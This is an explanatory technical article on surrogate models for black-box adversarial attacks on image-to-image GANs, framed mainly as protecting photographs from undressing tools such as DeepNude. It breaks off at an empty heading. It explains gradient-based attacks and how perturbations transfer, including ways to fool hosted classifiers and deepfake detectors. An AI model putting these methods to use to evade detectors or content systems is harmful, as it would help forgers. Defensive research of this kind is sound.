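# Surrogate models in black-box adversarial attacks on image-to-image GANs

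## Image-to-image GANs and why someone would attack them

An image-to-image GAN (generative adversarial network) is a neural network that takes a picture and returns an altered version of it. It might turn a horse into a zebra or make a black-haired person blond. The name comes from a training method that sets two networks against each other. Engineers use these networks to enhance photographs and to generate street scenes for training self-driving cars. Other people have used them to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes.

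Like most neural networks that process images, image-to-image GANs can fail because of a change to the input that is too faint for a person to notice. To find such a change, an attacker normally needs the network's gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The attacker cannot compute this gradient directly when the network runs on someone else's server. One solution is to compute gradients on a surrogate model, a network the attacker has full access to, instead of on the hidden target model.

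### Generator and discriminator

The training method dates from 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training a generator $G$ together with a discriminator $D$. The generator makes pictures. The discriminator takes a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Their generator started from random noise, whereas an image-to-image generator starts from a picture. If $X$ is the set of input pictures (horses, say) and $Y$ the set of pictures of the desired kind (zebras), the objective is

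$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D(G(x)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_y$ is an average over real pictures from $Y$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ an average over inputs from $X$. Training the discriminator raises the sum, by moving $D(y)$ towards 1 for real zebras and $D(G(x))$ towards 0 for generated ones. Training the generator lowers the second term, the only one it affects, and the way to lower it is to produce zebras that the discriminator rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues likened the pair to counterfeiters and police. They proved that with unlimited capacity the contest ends when generated and real pictures follow the same distribution and the discriminator can do no better than answer 1/2 every time. Actual networks have limited capacity, and they conceded that the proof does not cover them. Once training is over, the generator does its work alone.

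The simplest way to train an image-to-image generator is with matched pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Pix2pix, released by Berkeley researchers in 2017, works this way. Some tasks have no such pairs, since nobody has a photograph of a particular horse as a zebra. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN for these tasks in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. CycleGAN learns from two unmatched sets of pictures. They trained the horse-and-zebra version on 939 pictures of horses and 1,177 of zebras.

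Without pairs, the objective above leaves too much open. A generator that answered each horse with some arbitrary zebra, in a different pose on a different field, could satisfy the discriminator perfectly. CycleGAN closes the gap with a second generator, $F$, which translates from $Y$ back to $X$ and has a discriminator of its own, and with a penalty for failing to return to the starting point:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

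The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. A horse turned into a zebra and back has to come out as the same horse, so the zebra image must preserve the horse's pose and surroundings. Zhu and colleagues gave this penalty ten times the weight of the adversarial terms and trained all four networks together for 200 passes through the data. The method changes colour and texture well but shape badly. When they tried to turn dogs into cats, the dogs hardly changed.

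### DeepNude and the defender as attacker

DeepNude, an application for Windows and Linux that came to public notice in June 2019, prompted much of the work on attacking these generators. According to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, the anonymous creator built it on pix2pix and trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women. Several networks in sequence located the clothes, masked them, guessed at the anatomy underneath and rendered the result in about 30 seconds on an ordinary computer. The creator withdrew the application within days, but in July Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still available on a popular hosting site. It also described a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found a naked version of one of her own pictures on a sex forum.

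In *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Yeh, Chen and colleagues pointed out that a fake harms the person in it even if a detector later catches it, and that anyone could rebuild DeepNude from CycleGAN or pix2pix. They proposed altering a photograph before its owner publishes it, so that the generator fails on it. The word "attacker" can be confusing at first, because researchers took it from work on image classifiers, where the attacker is whoever fools a useful system. When the system is an undressing tool, the attacker is the woman in the photograph, or a service that acts for her.

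The same technique also works against harmless generators. Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020), in *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*, studied translators for street scenes and showed that even a small rotation of the input, two degrees in one example, could spoil the output. In this setting the attacker is malicious, and the research serves as a warning to engineers.

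An attack depends on how much of the generator the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the weights, while a black-box attacker can at most query the generator, which means sending it an image and seeing what it returns. *Attack as the Best Defense* (Yeh, Chen et al., 2021) treats the black-box case as the realistic one because the operators of deepfake models generally conceal them. DeepNude fits that description poorly. It ran offline after a 155 MB download (The Next Web, *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women*, 2019), so its networks were on the user's own disk, where a determined defender could in principle have examined them. A defender can't do this with a tool that runs behind a website, and a woman who posts a photograph can't know which tool somebody will use on it.

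The other constraint is that the photograph must still look like itself. Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most by which any one of them may change. For an original photograph $x_0$ and an altered one $x^*$ this means

$$\|x^* - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x^* \in [0,1]^N$$

where the first expression is the largest change to any value and $N$ is the number of values in the picture. The budgets in this literature vary a good deal. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, while the default of Yeh and colleagues in 2020 was 0.2, or 51 steps, which is a generous reading of "imperceptible".

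### What counts as failure

Because an image-to-image GAN outputs a whole image, an attacker has to decide what counts as a failed output, whereas a classifier fails when it returns the wrong label.

In 2020 Yeh and colleagues attacked a CycleGAN that turns smiles into frowns. They first used its discriminator, which scores pictures as real or fake, to guide the attack, but this had little effect. Their explanation was that by the end of training the discriminator's gradient reflects only the subtle differences remaining between real pictures and good fakes. They then trained a second discriminator to favour the original kind of picture. The attack using this discriminator preserved the smile but left oily, iridescent spots on the face, while random noise had almost no effect.

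What worked was to measure the output directly. Write $T$ for the target generator, so that $T(x_0)$ is the fake it makes from the unprotected photograph. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{null}}(x^*) = \|T(x^*) - x_0\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{dist}}(x^*) = \|T(x^*) - T(x_0)\|^2$$

and each adds up the squared differences over all pixels. A nullifying attack makes the first as small as possible: the generator receives the altered photograph and hands back something close to the original, clothes and all. A distorting attack makes the second as large as possible, which drives the output away from the fake that the generator would have produced, in whatever direction takes it furthest.

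Yeh and colleagues object to this freedom of direction in their 2021 work because the distorting loss rewards damage anywhere in the picture. They argue that, when the attack is applied to DeepNude, the damage may land in the background, and a user who crops the picture still has a naked image of the victim. For ethical reasons they did not test this on an undressing tool, and their evidence comes from a generator that turns black hair blond. There the distorting attack scattered patches of blond and other colours across the portrait, so part of the intended edit went through, while the nullifying attack returned black hair. This supports their general complaint that distortion does not reliably block the edit, but it is weaker evidence for their claim about the background.

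Whether the complaint matters depends on what the defender wants. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, count an attack as a success when a viewer would notice that something is wrong with the picture and distrust it. That standard is sensible for a forged news photograph but weak for a fake nude, which can humiliate its subject even when everybody knows it is fake. Their numerical test requires an error of at least 0.05 between the disrupted output and the normal one, measured over the whole picture, so it doesn't distinguish damage to the body from damage to the background. Yeh and colleagues (2020) recommended distortion for defenders who want to expose the use of a generator and nullification for those who want viewers to see the true picture.

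Even so, two of their experiments from that year favour nullification. A user who gets an unchanged picture back will probably try again, so the researchers passed a nullified output through the smile-to-frown generator four times in a row. The smile survived, though the picture deteriorated. They also computed one perturbation against four generators by adding up the four losses. The nullifying version, which aims for the original photograph whichever generator is used, still worked on each. The distorting version was weaker, which they attributed to the different distortions partly cancelling each other.

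However, the attack nullified some edits better than others. On the researchers' own similarity score, which is 0 when the attack brings the output no closer to the original photograph, it reached 0.41 against a generator that makes people bald and 0.36 against the one for blond hair, but only 0.08 for added eyeglasses and 0.02 for the smile. They guess that the smile generator changes so little to begin with that a small perturbation is enough and a larger one overshoots.

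### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an $x^*$ within the budget that makes either loss small or large is projected gradient descent. Yeh and colleagues adopted it in 2020 from a paper on classifiers, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by Madry and colleagues. They credit that paper with identifying it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. For the nullifying loss, it works as follows.

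1. Start from the photograph $x_0$, plus random noise within the budget.
2. Run the current picture $x^*_t$ through the generator and compute the loss from the output.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of $x^*_t$.
4. Move each pixel a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
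6. Return to step 2 with the new picture, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In one line,

$$x^*_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x^*_t - \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla L_{\text{null}}(x^*_t))\big)$$

and for the distorting loss the minus becomes a plus. (The 2021 version by Yeh and colleagues scales the gradient to length 1 where this one takes its sign. It also has a plus in the nullifying case, which is right only if the loss carries a minus sign, as it does in their appendix.) Take a pixel with the value 0.98, a budget of 0.05 and a step of 0.01. The pixel may end up anywhere from 0.93 to 1. If the gradient keeps pointing towards darker values, it reaches 0.93 after five rounds, and from then on the clipping undoes every further step.

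Yeh and colleagues and Ruiz and colleagues published the first white-box attacks of this kind on deepfake generators in 2020, and Ruiz and colleagues describe the two projects as concurrent. Wang and colleagues had already claimed the first attack on image translators in January of that year, but they focused on attackers with no knowledge of the network. Ruiz and colleagues attacked several published generators with a budget of 0.05 and a distorting loss, and compared a single large step with twenty steps of 0.01. The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack passed their threshold for a noticeable distortion.

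| Generator | One step | Twenty steps from the original | Twenty steps from a random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarGAN (hair colour, age, gender) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD (street scenes) | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| CycleGAN (horses and zebras) | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| CycleGAN (photographs to Monet) | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation (facial expressions) | 0% | 34.9% | 30.4% |
| GANimation, budget 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 83.7% |

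The last column shows full projected gradient descent. When the attacker has the weights, a faint perturbation succeeds every time against all but one of these generators, and doubling the perturbation budget makes the attack succeed in most cases against that one. Repeating the gradient step matters far more than the random start, which did not change the success rate on four of the generators and lowered it slightly on GANimation.

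All of this assumes step 3. The rest of the loop needs no inside knowledge of the generator: one query returns $T(x^*_t)$, the defender already has $x_0$, and moving and clipping pixels is arithmetic on her own picture. The gradient is another matter. For the nullifying loss it is

$$\nabla L_{\text{null}}(x^*_t) = 2J^{\mathsf{T}}\,(T(x^*_t) - x_0)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the generator, the table of how much each output pixel moves when each input pixel moves, and $J^{\mathsf{T}}$ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The bracket is the gap between the output she got and the output she wants, and a single query reveals it. The Jacobian translates that gap into instructions for the input. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so its Jacobian has almost 39 billion entries. Someone who holds the weights never has to write them out, because backpropagation,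 which works backwards through the layers of the network, yields the product directly at about the cost of running the generator a few times. Someone with black-box access has no layers to work through. She can estimate the product by sending the target a great many slightly altered pictures, or she can compute it on a surrogate and hope that the two generators respond to small changes in similar ways.

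## What a surrogate model is and why attacks carry over

A surrogate model, which some papers call a substitute, is a model that the attacker has full access to and uses in place of the target to compute gradients. We write $S$ for the surrogate and, as before, $T$ for the target. In projected gradient descent, the attacker computes the loss and its gradient on $S$ instead of $T$, and the rest of the loop stays the same. She then uses the resulting perturbation against $T$, hoping that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model other than the one it was computed on.

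A surrogate stands in for a target model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Its layers, number of weights and training data can differ from the target's, as long as it responds similarly to small changes in the input. The attacker can compute a surrogate's gradient at any image without querying the target again, whereas a set of past queries provides only images and their outputs, without gradients.

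An attacker can also get a surrogate without querying the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, assume that the attacker cannot query the target, which they consider the most realistic case. Their attacker trains a surrogate on the same kind of data as the target's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used pretrained networks they had downloaded.

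### Training a surrogate on the target's outputs

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known procedure for making a surrogate from queries, which has five steps. The attacker knows nothing about the target's layers or training data and receives only a label for each picture, such as "7" for a handwritten digit.

1. Collect a few inputs that are typical of the task. For digits, ten pictures of each were enough.
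2. Choose a type of model that suits the task, such as a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over a picture).
3. Send every picture in the set to the target and record the label.
4. Train the surrogate on these pictures and labels.
5. Use the surrogate's Jacobian to make new pictures, add them to the set, and go back to step 3.

Step 5 is the original part. Papernot and colleagues first tried to pick new pictures with random noise, and the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. Their alternative starts from the pictures already in the set. If $Q_k$ is the set after $k$ rounds, the next set is

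$$Q_{k+1} = Q_k \cup \{\, x + \lambda\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x S_{T(x)}(x)) \;:\; x \in Q_k \,\}$$

where $T(x)$ is the label that the target gave to $x$, $S_{T(x)}(x)$ is the surrogate's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is a step size, usually 0.1. The gradient here is one row of the surrogate's Jacobian, which for a digit classifier has only ten rows, one per label. Each old picture thus produces one new picture, in which every pixel has moved by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score. The reasoning is that the surrogate needs the most examples where its output changes fastest. If it has the slope wrong there, the target's label for the new picture can correct it in the next round of training.

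The set doubles with every round, so 100 starting pictures lead to 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, the researchers made new pictures from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round from the fourth round on, which reduced the total after six rounds to 2,000 queries. They also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ from time to time, because repeated steps in one direction pushed pixels out of the permitted range.

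The researchers tested the method on machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google, which trained classifiers on customers' data but kept their workings hidden. They uploaded handwritten digits and received classifiers that were right about 92% of the time. They trained two types of surrogate, a neural network and a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), and altered 10,000 digits with a single gradient step on the surrogate and a budget of 0.3. The table gives the share of altered digits that the hosted classifier misclassified.

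| Queries | Amazon, neural network as surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression as surrogate | Google, neural network as surrogate | Google, logistic regression as surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These figures made the method famous, but they come from an easy case. The pictures were grey digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The budget of 0.3 allowed changes of about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, six times what Ruiz and colleagues allowed against deepfake generators. A digit is still legible after such a change, but the change would be conspicuous on a portrait. Amazon's classifier was also, according to its documentation, a logistic regression, the same type of model as the surrogate that did best against it at 800 queries.

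Even an inaccurate surrogate can produce attacks that transfer. Against a third service, MetaMind, the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Their surrogate classified only 67.00% of standard test digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the perturbations computed on it succeeded against MetaMind's classifier. A surrogate that started from 150 standard digits reached 81.20% accuracy and a transfer rate of 84.24%. For transfer, having the boundaries between labels in roughly the right places evidently matters more than classifying accurately.

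This is also why training a surrogate takes fewer queries than copying a network exactly. Papernot and colleagues contrast their work with that of Tramèr and colleagues, who needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network. Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train surrogates with over 100,000 parameters, which did not have to match the target's.

Perturbations computed on a surrogate can succeed more often than those computed on the target itself. In one experiment, researchers trained a digit classifier on perturbed pictures, a common defence, with perturbations of up to 0.15. At a budget of 0.4, perturbations computed directly on this classifier succeeded 43.29% of the time, and those computed on a surrogate 71.25%. Their explanation is that such training flattens the gradient close to the training pictures, which misleads an attacker who follows it,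 but leaves the classifier vulnerable a little further out, where the surrogate's gradient still points. When they trained with perturbations of 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time at a budget of 0.3 and 10.30% at 0.4. An operator who expects attacks of a certain size can therefore make them less effective by training with perturbations of that size.

### Why a perturbation carries over

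Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with a short derivation. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the target that the attacker wants to raise, let $g$ be its gradient at the original picture, and let $\hat{g}$ be the gradient of the same loss computed on the surrogate. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta^{\mathsf{T}} g$, which is the change in each pixel times the slope for that pixel, added up over all pixels. The algebra is simplest if the budget $\epsilon$ limits the total length of $\delta$ and not the change in each pixel. The attacker has only $\hat{g}$, so she takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along it, $\delta = \epsilon\, \hat{g}/\|\hat{g}\|$. The target's loss then rises by

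$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\, \|g\| \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\hat{g}^{\mathsf{T}} g}{\|\hat{g}\|\,\|g\|}$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It runs from -1 to 1, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. An attacker with the target's weights would step along $g$ itself and get a cosine of 1. The cosine is thus the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the switch to a surrogate, at least for small perturbations. With a limit on each pixel the expression changes somewhat, but alignment plays the same part.

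The factor $\|g\|$ is the target's sensitivity, which the attacker cannot influence. In the experiments, it was larger for models trained with weak regularisation (little penalty on complicated solutions), and those models were easier to attack.

Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The average for every pair was between 0.01 and 0.04, even though three of the networks were versions of one design (ResNet). Liu and colleagues fairly describe the gradients as almost orthogonal, but the cosines are larger than chance would typically produce. These networks take pictures with about 150,000 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, positive or negative. The networks therefore have a little in common, and the formula suggests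 that a transferred perturbation should keep a few per cent of its effect.

The results for small perturbations fit this. An average change of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness steps per pixel (measured as a root mean square) was enough to make any one network fail on all 100 test photographs, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. When Liu and colleagues raised the change to about 23 steps, the other networks were right on only 5% to 39%. Random noise of the same size left them right on 67% to 86%, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result. However, 23 steps is a large change, since a budget of 0.05 on each pixel cannot produce an average change above 13.

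A first-order formula is unreliable for larger perturbations, and for these Liu and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the label that each of five networks gave as they moved away from it in two directions, one along the gradient of one of the networks (VGG-16) and one at random. For every network, the region with the correct label was a small patch around the original, and the edges of the five patches nearly coincided. A step along VGG-16's gradient that is long enough to leave one patch therefore leaves the others as well. The edges were closer to the original along this gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its patch where it alone gave a wrong label, which may be how a tiny perturbation fools only one network. The map covers only two directions around one photograph, so it illustrates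 the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Transfer was much worse when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. Perturbations computed on one network to get a chosen label, such as "sea lion" for a pug, got that label from another network at most 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues improved on this by computing one perturbation against four networks at once, on the theory that whatever works on four is likely to work on a fifth. The network they had left out then gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the photographs, at an average change of about 30 steps. They also tested the attack on Clarifai, a commercial classifier they had not queried when building it. Of the pictures computed on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph and 18% received one close to the chosen label, by the researchers' own judgement. For pictures computed on VGG-16 alone, the figures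 were 57% and 2%.

A nullifying attack on a generator resembles a targeted attack on a classifier, which is the harder kind, because both must produce one specific output. A distorting attack succeeds with any damage to the output. The analogy is loose because a classifier either gives the chosen label or doesn't, whereas a generated picture can protect the person in it without matching the original exactly. Still, the analogy gives some reason to expect distortion to transfer more easily than nullification.

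The complexity of the surrogate also affects how well attacks transfer. Demontis and colleagues trained targets to tell handwritten eights from nines on 5,900 digits, and trained surrogates on 5,900 other digits without querying the targets. They made a simple and a complicated version of each type of surrogate by turning regularisation up or down. On average, attacks made with the simple versions transferred better, even when those versions had only a fifth of the data. The researchers' explanation is that a complicated model fits quirks of its training sample, so its loss has many small bumps, and gradient steps climb the nearest one. The bumps move when the training sample changes, so the target, which was trained on different data, probably lacks the bump the attacker found. A simple model has only broad slopes, which are much the same whatever the sample.

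However, perturbations computed on simple surrogates had to be larger and more visible to succeed. The comparison also holds only within one type of model, and the models tested were tiny ones for 784-pixel images. I would hesitate to tell someone who wants to protect a portrait to pick the simplest surrogate available. They also can't check the alignment beforehand, because computing the cosine requires the target's gradient, which they don't have.

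### Architecture, pretraining and training data

An attacker who cannot measure alignment has to guess which features of a surrogate will produce it. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made an early attempt to find out in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, again with handwritten digits. Perturbations computed on a logistic regression fooled a support vector machine, also a linear classifier in their setup, 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Neural networks were the hardest to fool. Perturbations from other types of model succeeded against them at most 38.27% of the time, whereas neural networks trained on separate samples of the data misclassified at least 49% of each other's perturbed digits. This favours a surrogate of the same type as the target, though the tests for the two figures used slightly different perturbation budgets.

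Later work offers a far more detailed comparison. In September 2026 Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested 60 deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that label a picture as authentic or fake. The attacker here is a forger who wants a fake to pass. The 60 detectors were all the combinations of three features:

- six backbones, the network designs that do most of the work, of which three were convolutional networks and three were transformers (a newer design that relates patches of the picture to one another);
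- two kinds of pretraining, the training a network receives on another task beforehand, here either ImageNet photographs or face recognition;
- five sets of fakes for the final training, covering face swaps, transferred expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all of these together.

Each of the 60 detectors served as both surrogate and target, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs. The researchers used each surrogate to perturb 2,000 fakes with a budget of 8/255, using two attacks: AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and CW-EOT. CW-EOT averages the gradient over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, so that the perturbation does not depend on the exact position of each pixel. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogate itself. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%.

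The results behind these averages differ widely between pairs. For each feature, the researchers compared pairs that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other features fixed. The table shows how much sharing each feature raised the success rate, in percentage points.

| Feature shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
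| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their ranking by size depends on the attack. AutoAttack benefits most from a shared backbone, and CW-EOT from shared pretraining and training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks of the same design have similar gradients near an image, while networks with the same training history rely on similar cues even if their designs differ. They did not measure gradients, so this remains a conjecture. The pretraining effect is the most useful to an attacker in practice, because developers often start from published networks, and further training on a new task does not seem to remove a network's existing weaknesses.

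The researchers also tested an attacker with many surrogates, counting a fake as successful if any perturbation from any permitted surrogate, with either attack, got past the target. With all 59 other detectors as surrogates, 96.37% of fakes succeeded. Excluding surrogates that had the target's backbone or its full set of training fakes lowered this to 64.48%. That exclusion was only partial, because it kept surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, which was the most helpful shared feature under CW-EOT. Both figures are also upper bounds, because an attacker without feedback from the target cannot tell which perturbed version will succeed. A forger might be able to try several versions, but a woman who posts a photograph publishes only one, so the averages of 7% and 20% are closer to her situation. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they cannot say how much of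 the variation between pairs is due to chance.

All of this evidence comes from classifiers, which output labels rather than pictures, and much of the boundary explanation depends on that. A classifier's output flips when the input crosses a boundary, and if two classifiers have nearly the same boundaries, one sufficiently long step crosses both. An image-to-image GAN has no such boundary because its output changes gradually. The derivation by Demontis and colleagues applies more readily to GANs because it requires only a loss that is a single number, as the nullifying and distorting losses are. However, the gradient of such a loss depends on how roughly 200,000 output values respond to the input, compared with ten for a digit classifier. Measurements on classifiers don't show how well the gradients of two generators align.

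## How a surrogate's gradient stands in for the hidden one

Writing out the gradient for an image-to-image GAN shows which part a surrogate must approximate accurately and which part the attacker can get from the target.

### The gradient of the nullifying loss

Let $T_i(x^*)$ be the $i$-th value in the target's output and $x_{0,i}$ the matching value in the original photograph, so that the nullifying loss is the sum of the squared gaps $(T_i(x^*) - x_{0,i})^2$. Now change one input value, $x^*_j$, a little. Each output value $i$ responds at the rate $J_{ij} = \partial T_i / \partial x^*_j$, an entry of the Jacobian. By the chain rule, the squared gap at $i$ changes at twice the gap times that rate. Adding up over all output values gives

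$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{null}}}{\partial x^*_j} = 2\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{ij}\, d_i, \qquad d = T(x^*) - x_0$$

The sum runs down column $j$ of the Jacobian, so the gradient for all the input values is $2J^{\mathsf{T}}d$. For each input pixel, this is twice the sum of the errors in all the output pixels, each weighted by how strongly the input pixel affects that output pixel. The distorting loss has the same gradient with $T(x_0)$ in place of $x_0$, and the attacker gets $T(x_0)$ by sending the target the original photograph once.

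The formula has two ingredients, the Jacobian $J$ and the output difference $d$. An attacker who computes everything on a surrogate $S$ gets both of them from the wrong model. Her gradient is $2J_S^{\mathsf{T}}(S(x^*) - x_0)$, where $J_S$ is the surrogate's Jacobian, and it differs from the true one by

$$2(J_S - J)^{\mathsf{T}}\,(T(x^*) - x_0) \;+\; 2J_S^{\mathsf{T}}\,(S(x^*) - T(x^*))$$

The left term comes from the error in the Jacobian and the right term from the error in the output. A single query removes the right term. The target returns a whole picture, so the attacker can send it $x^*$, subtract $x_0$ from what comes back, and use the gradient

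$$2J_S^{\mathsf{T}}\,(T(x^*) - x_0)$$

The attacker can estimate the hidden gradient with ordinary backpropagation through the surrogate. Backpropagation multiplies the surrogate's transposed Jacobian, $J_S^{\mathsf{T}}$, by whatever output errors she supplies, and she supplies the target's errors instead of the surrogate's.

Using the target's output instead of the surrogate's to compute the gradient also changes where the attack stops. The gradient no longer vanishes when the surrogate returns the original photograph while the target is still producing the fake, but only when the target itself returns the original. In projected gradient descent, one query per step would be enough both to check whether the last step lowered the loss and to compute the difference between the target's output and the original for the next step. These conclusions come from algebra and still need testing on real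 generators.

A similar method has been tested on classifiers. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) uses a loss that compares the scores of two labels. The target's output determines which two, and the attack differentiates their scores on the surrogate. The target thus supplies the output part of the gradient calculation, and the surrogate supplies the Jacobian. But a classifier's output is much less informative than an image, so it can correct less of the surrogate's gradient.

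### A two-pixel example

Take a generator with two pixels and the following Jacobians for the target and the surrogate:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Row 1 of $J$ means that the first output pixel moves by 0.9 for each unit of change in the first input pixel and by 0.1 for each unit in the second. Suppose the output difference is $d = (1, -0.5)$, so the first output pixel is too bright by 1 and the second is too dark by 0.5. The loss is $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. This example ignores the limits on pixel values.

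The true gradient is $2J^{\mathsf{T}}d = 2 \times (0.9 \times 1 + 0 \times (-0.5),\; 0.1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.5)) = (1.8, -0.6)$. To lower the loss, the attacker should darken the first input pixel and brighten the second.

With the surrogate's Jacobian and the same difference, the attacker gets $2J_S^{\mathsf{T}}d = (0.7, 0.2)$ and darkens both input pixels. Darkening the second is a mistake, caused by its effect on the first output pixel being 0.4 in the surrogate but only 0.1 in the target. The cosine similarity to the true gradient is still about 0.83, because the first input pixel matters most and she changes it in the right direction.

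If she makes no query and uses the surrogate's own output difference, $(0.2, -0.6)$, the gradient becomes $(-0.16, -0.56)$ and its cosine similarity with the true gradient falls to 0.04. The table shows the loss after one step of length 0.1 against each gradient, assuming the target's Jacobian stays constant over the step.

| Jacobian | Output difference | Gradient | Cosine with true gradient | Loss after one step |
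| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target's | Target's | (1.8, -0.6) | 1 | 1.07 |
| Surrogate's | Target's | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Surrogate's | Surrogate's | (-0.16, -0.56) | 0.04 | 1.25 |

I chose the last difference to make the point. In other cases the two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one could make the gradient worse.

The cosine also overestimates how much of the true gradient's loss reduction the surrogate achieves when the attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the same amount. For a move of $\alpha$ per pixel, the true signs lower the loss by about $2.4\alpha$ and the surrogate's signs by $1.2\alpha$, half as much.

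The target's Jacobian in this example is nearly diagonal, meaning that each input pixel mainly affects the output pixel in the same place. Yeh and colleagues argue that real image-to-image GANs have this property, since a translated portrait keeps its layout. When they changed a single pixel in a test portrait, the blond-hair generator's output changed only in a small area. If the property holds in general, any competent surrogate will share it, so the surrogate's and target's gradients will have something in common. But the size of the diagonal entries depends on the generator, and a generator that repaints a region has to make many output pixels there depend on distant input pixels.

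### Applying the surrogate's perturbation directly

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to run the whole attack on it without querying the target. This is the only option for a woman who doesn't know which generator somebody will use on her photograph. She has to accept both errors, and the procedure doesn't measure how large they are.

In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is the fraction of the white-box gain that a transferred attack keeps. Some experiments agree closely. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), the cosine almost perfectly predicted how well attacks transferred between different arrangements of one defence. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports a significant but looser link for every pair of surrogate and target. Attacks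 transferred best from surrogates at a particular stage of training. After that stage transfer got worse, often without an appreciable fall in the cosine. The researchers measured the cosine on unaltered pictures, which may be part of the reason, because an attack moves away from the unaltered picture and needs a good gradient along the whole path.

For attackers who cannot measure the cosine between a surrogate's gradient and the target's, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) proposes comparing surrogates trained by different methods and preferring the methods whose gradients agree best on average. It justifies this with the triangle inequality for angles, which implies that two directions close to a third cannot be far from each other. But the inequality constrains little at the angles in question. If one surrogate's gradient is 88 degrees from the target's (a cosine of about 0.03)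 and 60 degrees from a second surrogate's, the second could be anywhere between 28 and 148 degrees from the target's. The paper's rankings did hold up in later tests on other architectures, so the approach may work in practice for some other reason.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

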